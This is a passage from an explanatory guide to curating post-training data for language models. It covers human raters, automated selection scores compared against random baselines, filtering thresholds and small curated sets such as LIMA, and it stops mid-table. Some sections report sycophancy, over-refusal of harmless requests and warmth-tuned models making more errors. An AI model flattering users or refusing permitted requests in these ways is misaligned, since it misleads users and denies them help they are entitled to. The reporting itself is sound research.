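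Responses that seemed more assertive also scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be perfect), but this may be because good answers deserve more confidence. The comparison with the researchers' own labels is better evidence of a bias, though the researchers knew what they were looking for and call their labels only an estimate of the truth. The models are also from 2023. Today's models make fewer crude mistakes, so the errors that remain are probably harder for raters to see.

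Suppose a third basil answer reads: "Yellow leaves always mean thirst. Water it every morning." A rater who doesn't garden may well prefer this answer to response A, which tells the user to check the soil first. Attention checks won't remove this rater, and if the other raters don't garden either, a majority vote won't correct the rating.

### Experts and crowds

One remedy is to hire people who know the subject. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that automated scoring already beats non-expert raters in many cases, so only high-quality human ratings can improve it further. It adds that experts who can judge long answers are notoriously hard to hire.

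How much expertise adds depends on the task. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared an expert with crowd workers who labelled hate speech in German TikTok comments. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Kappa was 0.73 between the expert and the majority, 0.65 on average between the expert and individual workers, and 0.47 between one worker and another. Majority voting therefore reproduced most of the expert's labels, at least on this task. Pairs of workers agreed 56% to 69% of the time on contested topics and more than 90% of the time on clear ones, so a developer could send only the contested items to an expert.

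*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recruited 165 crowd workers in the US to classify texts. The workers consistently agreed with other human coders less than those coders agreed among themselves. The workers also disagreed more with each other on texts that had divided the coders, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from the texts and would have remained with better workers.

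Experts disagree too. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from language models on 60 shared examples. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 on how well a response soothed the user and 0.69 on how well it reframed the problem, but 0.40 on a third quality called Endorse. With so few examples, the true value for Endorse could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. A developer who treated either expert's Endorse ratings as the correct answers would be training partly on one person's opinion.

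### The people who review ChatGPT

Companies have become less open about their raters. Chalkidis found nothing further about hiring, selecting or preparing raters in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention "several data work platforms" that recruit and manage its workers. Most of what outsiders know about recent practice comes from workers and leaks.

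The fullest recent account of raters' work is *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), from the news site 404 Media. Based on leaked documents and real prompts, it describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and rate and criticise the replies. OpenAI wants them to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to stop it describing itself as if it were human.

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes more of the rubric. Reviewers check whether the response answers the prompt and whether it contains flattery, condescension, emojis or too much "AI-speak". ChatGPT is allowed to write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". The work pays more than $50 an hour, but one reviewer called it "very rote" and complained that the rules kept changing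 and often contradicted each other.

Constantin adds that reviewers don't see usernames but can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, sometimes including where the person may live. The summary could help a reviewer work out what the user wanted, but it also reduces the user's privacy. Both articles draw on 404 Media's reporting, so neither is independent confirmation of it. OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can get past its privacy filter, and Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

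Under this rubric, reviewers should rate the plain basil answer above the gushing one. The confident advice to water every morning might still pass, because Project Lily's reviewers flag only obvious factual mistakes. Tech Times UK infers that other teams check accuracy. If they do, dividing the work makes sense, since Hosking and colleagues found that raters struggle to judge accuracy separately from their general impression. If OpenAI used the style ratings alone, it could end up with a model that sounds more modest but still makes factual errors.

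A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for having AI do their work. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes audits for such shortcuts at agencies that have more than 10,000 contractors between them. These shortcuts mean the developer pays human rates for a chatbot's preferences. Agreement statistics are poor at detecting them, because contractors who paste their tasks into the same chatbot will agree with each other very well.

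Some bad ratings are the employer's fault. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers problems including unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training. If a company's instructions conflict, two conscientious raters can follow different ones, and a filter that removes the outlier may remove the rater who read the latest instructions.

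### When to keep disagreement

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear guidelines, which a developer should fix, from disagreement caused by raters' beliefs and experience, which the developer should record. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found many examples of the second kind in two preference datasets. Raters disagreed when a prompt had more than one reasonable reading, when they liked different layouts, when the request was a matter of taste, and when they had different views on whether or how a model should refuse. Yet the original public release of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, left out samples with high disagreement. Such a filter removes careless ratings, but it also removes prompts on which users would disagree.

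Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right way to check raters depends on why the developer consults them. Raters may stand in for the developer, provide evidence, or represent the public and have some authority to decide.

| Role of the rater | Example question | Suitable check | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the developer | Which response best fits company policy? | Agreement with the developer's own answers | Majority |
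| Witness to a fact | Is this response true? | Relevant knowledge, agreement between raters | Majority can be defended |
| Witness to public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | A representative sample | Keep the percentages |
| Representative of the public | Should the system be allowed to write this? | A random or representative sample, with the developer's consent to be bound | Needs a separate argument about fairness |

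OpenAI and Meta screened raters to stand in for the companies' own judgment. That is reasonable when the ratings are meant to apply a company's policy, but it would be circular to present them as the public's preferences. The raters' countries and values matter for the same reason. Coyne recommends splitting the judgment into parts and using a different process for each.

For the basil question, a developer could have gardeners check whether the watering advice is right, and hold them to strict agreement tests. Whether the answer should be two sentences or ten is a matter of taste. If 60% of raters prefer the short version, a majority vote records only that preference, and a filter based on agreement may then drop people who reliably prefer long answers. To find out whether such a rater is careless or just has different taste, the developer can include some questions with known answers, which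 a careless rater will fail, and repeat a few comparisons later, when a careless rater will contradict earlier choices. A careful rater who likes detail will get the known questions right and pick the long version again.

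## Scoring examples automatically and testing the scores against random choice

Human raters can't read millions of conversations, so developers use software to score most of the pool and train on the examples that score best. To test a score, they can train one model on the chosen examples and another on the same number picked at random. Early papers usually compared the chosen examples with the whole pool instead. When two research groups ran the random comparison in 2024, most of the scores they tested did not beat random choice.

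### Judges and reward models

The simplest method is to have an LLM judge rate each example. AlpaGasus (2023) has GPT-3.5 rate examples from 1 to 5 and keeps those with the highest ratings, as Diddee and Ippolito explain in *Chasing Random* (2024). DEITA (2023) needs fewer calls to a large model. ChatGPT writes more complex or better versions of some examples and rates them. The developer trains a separate scorer on those ratings and runs it over the whole pool. DEITA then adds examples to the training set one at a time, comparing each candidate with those already chosen to avoid near-copies.

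Coarse ratings produce many ties. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) had open models rate 89 million turns of conversation, most of them about images, on four criteria. On formatting, 97.2% of the turns got a 4 or a 5, so a cutoff at 4 would remove only 2.8% of them, and a cutoff at 5 would depend on a distinction that the judge may make arbitrarily. A finer scale doesn't always help. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on a small open model from China's Zhongguancun Academy, describes choosing the best 30,000 of 277,298 recordings of AI agents working on software. The lowest and median scores among the chosen recordings were both 97, so at least half of them were tied at the cutoff.

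The ZGCM team calibrated the judge for its general SFT data against human-annotated examples. Calibration matters because a rating has no fixed meaning. Suppose people find 95% of the examples rated 5 acceptable, but only 60% of those rated 4. A developer who assumed that 4 meant "good" would accept many bad examples. The team kept the top tier, sent borderline examples for further checks and discarded the rest.

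A reward model can give any number as a score, so it produces fewer ties, but its scores are less reliable for comparing answers to different prompts. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes using both kinds of score, which often disagreed. Meta kept an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter or if Llama 3, acting as the judge, gave it the maximum rating.

Judges are expensive to run on millions of examples. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to reproduce a large model's ratings with a much smaller model. They had the large model, DeepSeek-V3, rate answers to maths and science questions on five qualities, including logic and factual accuracy. They then trained simple classifiers to predict those ratings from the small model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while reading. The classifiers predicted the exact rating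 only modestly well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that reaches 100% when every prediction is right) of about 50% to 60%. They were better at separating high-rated answers from low-rated ones, with an F1 score of 80% to 90%, which is probably good enough for a first pass.

### Perplexity and difficulty

Other scores measure how well a model predicts the text. If the model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its loss (the average of −ln p) is about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here 4, which means the model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Some developers keep the examples with the highest perplexity because the model seems to have the most to learn from them. Others keep examples from the middle of the range because text that is very hard to predict may be garbled.

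Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) tries to separate a hard answer from one that is merely unusual. It divides the loss on the answer when the model sees the question by the loss on the answer alone:

IFD = loss(answer given question) / loss(answer alone)

The figures below are invented.

| Answer to the basil question | Loss given the question | Loss alone | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with advice on watering | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.50 |
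| B, mostly gushing | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| A pancake recipe, pasted in by mistake | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.00 |

The method keeps the examples with the highest scores, on the theory that the model hasn't yet learned how to get from these questions to their answers. But the question also doesn't help when the answer is unrelated to it, and the pancake recipe has the highest score in this table. Before scoring, the developer briefly trains the model on about 1,000 varied examples so that it can use the question, but the recipe is still irrelevant to its question after this training.

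IFD also depends on length. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* that the instructions selected by IFD from one large dataset averaged just 42 tokens. They explain that short texts tend to get excessively high perplexities. Selecting by loss on the whole example instead favoured simple instructions with long responses.

### Similarity to target examples

LESS and RDS+ both need target examples, a small set of questions and answers of the kind the developer wants the model to handle well. They search the pool for training examples that should help the model with these targets.

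LESS compares examples by their gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each trainable parameter, showing how a small change to that parameter would change the loss on the example. If two examples have gradients that point in the same direction, training on one should also improve the model on the other. In a model with only two parameters, for instance, a target might have the gradient (3, 4). A pool example's gradient of (6, 8) points in the same direction, so the cosine similarity is 1. A gradient of (4, −3) is at a right angle to the target's, so the similarity is 0, and training on that example should neither help nor hurt the model on the target.

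Real models have billions of parameters, so LESS trains only a small add-on to the model and compresses the add-on's gradients before comparing them. The developer first trains on a random part of the pool and saves several checkpoints, because an example that helps early in training may not help later. LESS computes the similarity at each checkpoint, multiplies it by the learning rate at that point and adds up the results. If there are several groups of targets, a pool example gets its score from the group it matches best.

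RDS+ compares hidden states instead of gradients. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, run each example through the model and average the last layer's hidden states over all its tokens, giving later tokens more weight because their hidden states reflect more of the text. In a text of L tokens, the weight of token i is i / (1 + 2 + ... + L), so the tokens of a three-token text get weights of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The score of a pool example is the cosine similarity between its weighted average and a target example's. In a test that selected 10,000 examples at a time, the average score on seven benchmarks was 46.4 with this weighting, 45.8 with equal weights and 45.4 with the final token alone.

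Each pool example now has one score per target. Ivison and colleagues combine them by round-robin selection:

1. Take the first target and add the pool example most similar to it.
2. Move to the next target and add its most similar example, skipping any that are already in the set.
3. After the last target, go back to the first and add its next-best match.
4. Stop when the set is full.

Suppose the developer wants four examples and has two targets, a question about houseplants and a sum with percentages. The similarities are again invented.

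| Pool example | Similarity to the houseplant question | Similarity to the percentage sum |
|---|---|---|
| Overwatered fern | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| Pruning a rose | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Repotting an orchid | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Discount on a coat | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 0.10 | 0.58 |

Round-robin selection picks the fern, the coat, the rose and the bill. Ranking by average similarity would pick all three plant examples and only the coat from the sums, because the plant scores are higher. In the real data, similarities were generally higher for GSM8K, a test of school maths, than for AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, so averaging would have filled the set with maths. To select for all seven benchmarks at once, Ivison and colleagues scored each pool example by its closest target on each benchmark, then selected examples for each benchmark in turn. This method averaged 50.9, compared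 with 47.9 for ranking by average score.

### Duplicates, difficulty and balance

Scoring examples one at a time can't show that two good examples are nearly the same. Exact copies are easy to find by matching text. To find near-copies, *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025), on a small model from the company Motif Technologies, uses Jaccard similarity. This is the number of text fragments that two examples share divided by the number that appear in either. If two conversations contain 100 different fragments between them and share 90, they score 0.9, the threshold at which Motif treated them as duplicates. Removing exact copies and near-copies eliminated about 200,000 of roughly 4 million examples.

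Meta's filter for Llama 3 grouped conversations with similar meanings, even if their wording differed, and ranked each group by quality score times difficulty score. Going down the ranking, it kept a conversation only if it wasn't too similar to any already kept. Meta estimated difficulty partly by having Llama 3 list the separate intentions in a prompt, assuming that requests with more intentions are harder. Multiplying the scores favours hard examples quite strongly. If both scales run from 1 to 3, a middling answer to a hard request (2 × 3 = 6) ranks above an excellent answer to an easy one (3 × 1 = 3).

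When a program can check the answers, a developer can measure difficulty directly. For reinforcement learning, the ZGCM team had the model attempt each problem several times and dropped the problems it usually solved. The team also kept the software recordings balanced by taking no more than 800 from any one code repository, however well they scored.

### Choosing 10,000 examples from 5.8 million

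Ivison and colleagues ran the largest public comparison of these scores. Their main pool contained all the data that the Allen Institute for AI had considered for its Tülu 2 model, which came to 5.8 million examples after they removed exact duplicates. About 94% came from two collections, FLAN and Open Orca. For each of seven benchmarks, they used each method to select 10,000 examples, trained a separate Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on those examples, and tested it on that benchmark. They did this with the whole pool and with a random sample of 200,000 examples from it.

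| Method | Average, pool of 200,000 | Average, pool of 5.8 million | AlpacaEval, pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 53.5 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Not run | Not run |
| Similarity, GTR embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 | 43.8 |
| Similarity, NV-Embed model | 42.7 | 41.6 | 10.9 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 29.0 |
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 15.1 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 12.5 |
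| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 44.6 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 2.5 |

An embedding model is trained specifically to turn texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. Perplexity and IFD did worse than random choice with both pools, and all three versions did worse still with the larger one. A larger pool contains more useful examples, which helps when the score is good, but it also contains more poor examples that a bad score can select.

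Unlike perplexity, IFD and random choice, RDS+ used sample questions from the benchmarks themselves as its targets, from eight for GSM8K to 500 for SQuAD, a test of short answers about a passage. Its lead of 9.4 points over balanced random choice therefore reflects both the method and this knowledge of the tests. The comparison is fair if a developer knows what its model will be used for, but it is less informative for a general chat model, whose users ask about all kinds of things.

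The ranking also depends on the benchmark. IFD scored well below random choice on average but far above it on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares chat answers. With the smaller pool, it also beat RDS+ there, 45.9 to 42.3. According to Ivison and colleagues' chart of what each method selected, IFD favours ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT, and high perplexity favours FLAN, which consists mostly of older language tasks. One sentence in the paper swaps the two, but the benchmark results fit the chart, since ChatGPT-style answers do well on AlpacaEval. On SQuAD, which compares the model's words with the expected answer, IFD scored 46.6 and balanced random choice 78.0. Part of that gap may come from wordy answers that included the correct answer.

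### Larger selections and the cost of scoring

In a second experiment, Ivison and colleagues chose one set of 326,000 examples for all seven benchmarks and trained one model on it, which is closer to how developers build chat models. The set was the same size as the mixture that the Tülu 2 team had put together by hand.

| Selection | Average | AlpacaEval | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+, targets from the benchmarks | 50.9 | 45.6 | 89.0 |
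| RDS+, targets from Arena Hard | 50.4 | 59.4 | 81.3 |
| Tülu 2's own mixture | 49.5 | 54.4 | 86.9 |
| RDS+, targets from WildChat | 47.8 | 39.3 | 87.3 |
| Random, balanced | 47.5 | 43.2 | 87.9 |
| IFD | 35.7 | 57.4 | 17.0 |

The second and fourth rows show the results without sample questions from the benchmarks. Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, worked nearly as well as the benchmarks' own questions. WildChat's ordinary conversations did barely better than random choice.

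Arena Hard worked less well as a target when Ivison and colleagues repeated the test with a newer Llama model and the 4.8 million examples behind Tülu 3. It gave the best AlpacaEval score of any method, 84.5, but averaged only 67.3 across the seven benchmarks, compared with 74.7 for balanced random choice and 76.1 for RDS+ with benchmark targets. That 1.4-point lead over random choice is much smaller than in the first experiment, and it comes from a single training run. Random choice also beat Tülu 3's official mixture, which averaged 73.3, though that mixture may have been designed for things these benchmarks don't measure.

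Scoring is also worthwhile only if it improves the model more than using the same compute to train on extra random examples. By Ivison and colleagues' formulas, scoring an example with RDS+ takes a third of the compute needed to train on it for two passes, so scoring 5.8 million examples takes as much compute as training on 1.9 million. If the developer keeps only 10,000, scoring takes nearly 200 times as much compute as the training. With the compute needed to score the pool and train on the best 326,000 examples, the developer could instead train on about 2.3 million random ones. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ begins to beat random selection at equal compute when it selects around 326,000 examples. At that size, it also came within 0.1 points of training on the whole pool, using about 40% of the compute.

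LESS takes too much compute to pass such a test. Computing its gradients at three checkpoints takes one and a half times as much compute per example as training does, so training on the entire pool would take less. RDS+ needs less compute if a small model does the scoring. In a test on eight different models, data chosen by a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave an average score of 61.9, compared with 63.0 for data chosen by a 7-billion-parameter one.

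### The 2024 case for random choice

The two studies from 2024 used smaller selections and are mostly of historical interest, but they established the random baseline. Xia and colleagues tested six methods that score examples without an outside model, including LESS and IFD. They used each method to choose 10,000 examples from each of two large datasets, one of them the English part of WildChat, and trained two different base models on the selections. Compared with five random draws, none of the 24 combinations of method, dataset and model was significantly better. Their statistical test compares only a handful of benchmark scores at a time, so it could easily have missed a small improvement. ZIP, which selects examples that compress poorly together and so repeat each other little, did slightly better than all five random draws with both models on WildChat, but not on the other dataset.

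Xia and colleagues concluded that diversity matters more than quality, because most scoring methods worked better when the pool was sorted into clusters by topic and the best-scoring examples were taken from every cluster. For selection by highest loss, this raised the Llama 3 model's average from 47.6 to 52.5. But five random draws averaged 53.0, so clustering only undid the harm caused by selecting on loss. The scores didn't measure quality well, so the result may be better evidence about them than about quality in general.

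Diddee and Ippolito tested four selection methods (AlpaGasus, DEITA, IFD and choosing the longest responses) on four datasets of 15,000 to 196,000 examples. Only DEITA consistently beat random choice on AlpacaEval, and its lead shrank as the selection grew. On one dataset, IFD ranked first when selecting 5,000 examples and last when selecting 10,000. Gains on AlpacaEval came with little or no gain on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit. At the larger selection size, the two scores were almost negatively related.

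They also compared the cost of selecting data with the cost of training on all of it. For a dataset of about 200,000 examples, training on everything cost $216, while scoring the examples cost $50 with AlpaGasus, $130 with DEITA and $427 with IFD. On the three smaller datasets, both DEITA and IFD cost more than training on all the data. These are 2024 prices, and judges have become much cheaper since, but skipping selection may still be the simplest way for a small developer to save money.

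### What strict filters remove

More recent model reports often claim that filtering works. ZGCM-1 has one of the more detailed comparisons. The team trained the same base model on three versions of one pool of examples. The first version went through only basic checks, the second left out examples that the quality filter had marked for review or deletion, and the third kept only examples that passed the strictest checks.

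| Filter | Examples | Average of six tests | Reasoning (BBH) | Maths (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic checks | 2.08 million | 67.78 | 58.49 | 74.12 | 73.78 |
| Broad filter | 1.833 million | 67.98 | 65.08 | 77.63 | 65.00 |
| Strict filter | 1.145 million | 68.83 | 68.59 | 75.43 | 67.56 |

The team concluded that quality matters more than volume. The average score rose while the data shrank by 45%, which is useful, but the whole gain came from BBH. The average on the other five tests fell from 69.64 with basic checks to 68.87 with the strict filter. The maths score fell by 2.2 points from the broad filter to the strict one. The programming score fell by 6.2 points between the first version and the last, or about ten of the benchmark's 164 problems.

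The comparison also lacks a random sample of 1.145 million examples from the same pool. Without one, we can't tell how much of the change came from the filter and how much from having less data. Since Ivison and colleagues could discard 94% of their pool with almost no loss, it's quite possible that a random cut would have done little harm here too.

Length filters have the same problem in a simpler form. Motif's developers tried removing short examples before SFT:

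| Minimum length | Average of seven tests | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.47 | 15.80 |
| 256 tokens | 30.88 | 20.40 |
| 1,024 tokens | 24.73 | 9.20 |

The mild cut helped a little and the severe one did a lot of damage. Motif ended up removing only examples under 24 tokens, which were unlikely to be complete exchanges. Xia and colleagues did get their best Llama 3 results by choosing long examples, but they chose the same number each time and took some from every topic cluster. Motif's severe cut made the dataset much smaller and probably removed whole kinds of task with short answers. The basil answer that tells the user to check the soil is about 30 tokens long, so it might pass Motif's final rule but would fail the other two.

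Wiedmann and colleagues similarly report that, for data combining images and text, keeping a broad range of examples worked better than filtering aggressively on their judge's ratings. A possible reason is that scores on two of their four criteria were inversely related. These criteria were whether answering a question requires the image and how well the question corresponds to the image. Captions scored well on the first and badly on the second, while questions about charts did the opposite. Requiring high scores on both would have removed much of two useful kinds of data.

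Filtering has worked better when the pool covers one kind of task and many of the answers are bad. Li and colleagues had one model answer maths and science questions, ranked the answers by their judge's ratings or by their classifiers' predictions, and trained a weaker model on the top 10%, 20% and so on. With either ranking, the selected answers generally gave better results than the same number chosen at random, though random choice sometimes did as well at intermediate percentages. A low rating in this pool often meant faulty reasoning, and removing those answers changed the subject matter little. In a mixed pool, a low rating may just mean that the example is a short translation or a table lookup.

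### Choosing a threshold

A developer who has a score still needs to decide how much of the pool to keep. A quick way to start is to read examples just above and below a possible cutoff. If a person can't tell which side they came from, the score isn't making a useful distinction there. The only reliable way to choose is to train several models with different cutoffs. Developers without a large pool of their own can do this with open data. The Swiss project described in *Apertus* (2025), for example, released its post-training data and evaluation code.

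Each filtered model needs several random baselines of the same size. In one of Xia and colleagues' experiments, the averages of five random draws ranged from 57.0 to 59.3. If that spread is typical, a single filtered run has to beat the random average by nearly two points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. The developer should also try a random baseline with the same mix of sources as the filtered set, because an improvement that came from a different mix could easily be credited to the scoring method. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, balancing the sources alone raised random choice from 15.1 to 29.0 on AlpacaEval.

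The keep rate has to vary too, because a score that works at one size can fail at another, as IFD did for Diddee and Ippolito. Suppose a developer with 200,000 conversations gets these invented results:

| Keep rate | Filtered | Random, average of three draws | Random, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.0 | 60.0 | |
| 75% | 60.6 | 59.8 | 59.2 to 60.4 |
| 50% | 61.9 | 59.5 | 58.8 to 60.2 |
| 25% | 60.1 | 59.0 | 58.0 to 60.1 |
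| 10% | 56.8 | 57.9 | 56.6 to 59.0 |

Keeping 50% of the data looks best. Keeping 25% matches the full pool, but so does one of the random draws. At 10%, the filter does worse than random choice, perhaps because it has removed entire topics.

TheAI developer should also compare the filter with random choice at equal compute. If scoring a conversation takes a third as much compute as training on it, as with RDS+, then scoring 200,000 conversations and training on 100,000 takes the same compute as training on about 167,000 random ones. That corresponds to a keep rate of 83%, where random choice scores about 59.9. The filter still scores two points higher. Its advantage would be larger if the developer could reuse the scores for later models, and smaller if the scores came from a judge that needed more compute.

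Finally, the developer should test the chosen model on measures that weren't used to choose the threshold. If an LLM judge both scored the data and graded the model, a higher grade may only show that the model has learned the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers. Useful measures include answer length, how often the model refuses harmless requests, how often it gives up a correct answer under pressure, and its accuracy in each language it serves. Suppose the model trained on the best 50% refuses 11% of harmless requests, while models trained on randomly chosen conversations refuse 4%. The developer could use the 75% cutoff instead, or search the 100,000 discarded conversations for those that taught the model to answer such requests.

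## Building a small set of exemplary conversations

Automated scores help developers sort a pool of conversations too large to read in full. Developers also put together a much smaller set, often a few thousand conversations or fewer, to shape the assistant's character, meaning how it behaves when a user is upset, mistaken or asking for something dangerous. People pick or write each conversation as an example for the model to follow. Because the set is small, each conversation has more influence on the model, and so does any bad habit that several of them share.

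### Planning the set

A random sample of real chats would contain mostly ordinary questions and few of the awkward moments in which character matters. A developer can avoid this by first listing the situations the set should cover, then finding or writing conversations for each. The table gives an invented plan for 3,000 conversations, with examples about plants.

| Situation | Conversations | Example | What the response should do |
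|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 1,200 | Why are my basil's leaves yellow? | Give the likely cause and a way to check it |
| Unclear request | 300 | My plant looks bad | Ask one useful question |
| The user is wrong | 400 | The user insists that yellow leaves always mean thirst | Disagree politely and explain |
| The model was wrong | 300 | The model recommended daily watering, and the user replies that the soil is soaked | Admit the mistake and correct the advice |
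| Harmful request | 200 | How can I poison my neighbour's tree without getting caught? | Decline and suggest a legal way to settle the dispute |
| Harmless request that sounds risky | 200 | What kills ivy for good? | Answer it |
| Upset user | 200 | The dying plant belonged to the user's late mother | Show sympathy and still give correct advice |
| Task with tools | 200 | Order more potting soil | Stay within the budget and report any problem |

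Some of these situations belong together in the set. If the model is trained only on conversations in which it gives way to a user who is right, it may learn to give way to everyone, so the set also needs users who are wrong. Likewise, a set with refusals needs harmless requests that sound risky.

Admissions of error are tricky to include because the conversation has to contain the error, such as a recommendation to water daily. Training only on the last response, where the model admits the error, keeps it from learning to make that recommendation.

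It's hard to predict how many examples each situation needs. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 single exchanges and found that it could already hold a coherent conversation. Adding 30 handwritten dialogues greatly improved its conversations. Refusals were harder to teach. The training set included 13 refusals, and the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten of these with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the malicious intent was implicit.

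### Voice and authors

Zhou and colleagues wanted the prompts to vary as much as possible and the responses to sound alike. In their early tests, a consistent format generally improved the model. Many of the answers they wrote themselves briefly acknowledge the question before answering it, so the model may do the same even when the user wants a one-word answer. An easy way to find such habits is to read a list of the first and last sentences of all the responses.

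A developer's own staff know what character they want the model to have, but they write slowly. Subject experts will catch bad advice, but each writes in a different voice, so somebody has to edit the results. A stronger model is cheap and consistent, but it can pass on its faults, even through text that looks harmless. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic had Claude write training conversations about ethics. They chose Claude Sonnet 4 over the more capable Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove.

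The user messages need editing too. Anthropic's researchers found that the users Claude invented wrote long, well-organised messages and introduced themselves by name, which real people rarely do. The researchers gave Claude a list of these faults and had it rewrite the messages.

### LIMA's thousand examples

LIMA popularized the small, carefully chosen training set. Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on exactly 1,000 examples, without preference training.

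| Source | Examples | How they chose or wrote them | Average response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | Top answers with high scores, 1,200 to 4,096 characters long, not in the first person | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | The same rules | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | Articles from a range of categories | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts | 150 | Picked by hand from the most upvoted stories and poems | 274 |
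| Super-Natural Instructions, a set of language tasks | 50 | One example from each of 50 tasks | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | Written by hand in a uniform tone | 334 |

This mixture is more uneven when measured by amount of text than by number of examples. The wikiHow articles are a fifth of the examples but about half of the text that the model learned to write.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003, a model trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's response the other 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. The researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts themselves, and they acknowledge that contact between the people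 writing training prompts and those writing test prompts may have helped LIMA.

From these results, Zhou and colleagues argued for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set should be enough for fine-tuning. They also found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher on a six-point scale than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers, while adding more answers of the same kind brought little benefit.

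In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the claim on tasks with checkable answers. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on LIMA's examples and others on 1,000 examples of a particular task. They also had GPT-4o pick the better response to each question, with ties allowed.

| Task | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model | GPT-4o preferred the task model |
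|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions that need several facts | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On maths, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was right less than a third as often as the other. LIMA's evaluation also used such preferences, from people and from GPT-4, so it could easily have missed a lack of skill.

The accuracy comparison is somewhat unfair to LIMA because the task examples came from the same sources as the test questions. Raghavendra and colleagues' analysis of mistakes is more informative. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as they added more, up to the full 7,500 for maths. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

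P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. The curve must flatten eventually, but it hadn't at 1,000 examples. Raghavendra and colleagues allow that the model may be learning to apply reasoning ability it already had, so a defender of the hypothesis could still argue that all the ability came from pretraining. Even so, the practical conclusion that a small set is enough is wrong, at least for maths.

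*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents LIMA as a case for using a few good examples rather than many poor ones. Current developers don't limit themselves to small sets, however; Olmo 3's SFT stage, for instance, uses 2.1 million examples. A small set can establish a format and a voice, but most skills need far more data.

### The cost of warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a developer can make an assistant friendlier without making it less accurate, as should be possible if fine-tuning teaches only style. They used a set about the size of LIMA's, with 1,617 ShareGPT conversations containing 3,667 ChatGPT responses. To avoid pushing the models toward one kind of task, they sampled equally from factual, creative, technical, advice, refusal and other conversations. They then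 instructed GPT-4o to make each response sound warmer while preserving its meaning and facts.

They fine-tuned five models on the result: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. The warm versions made more errors than the originals on all four tests. The increase was 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, 8.4 on common falsehoods and 8.6 on medicine. Adding a personal remark or a false belief to the question often widened the gap.

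| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
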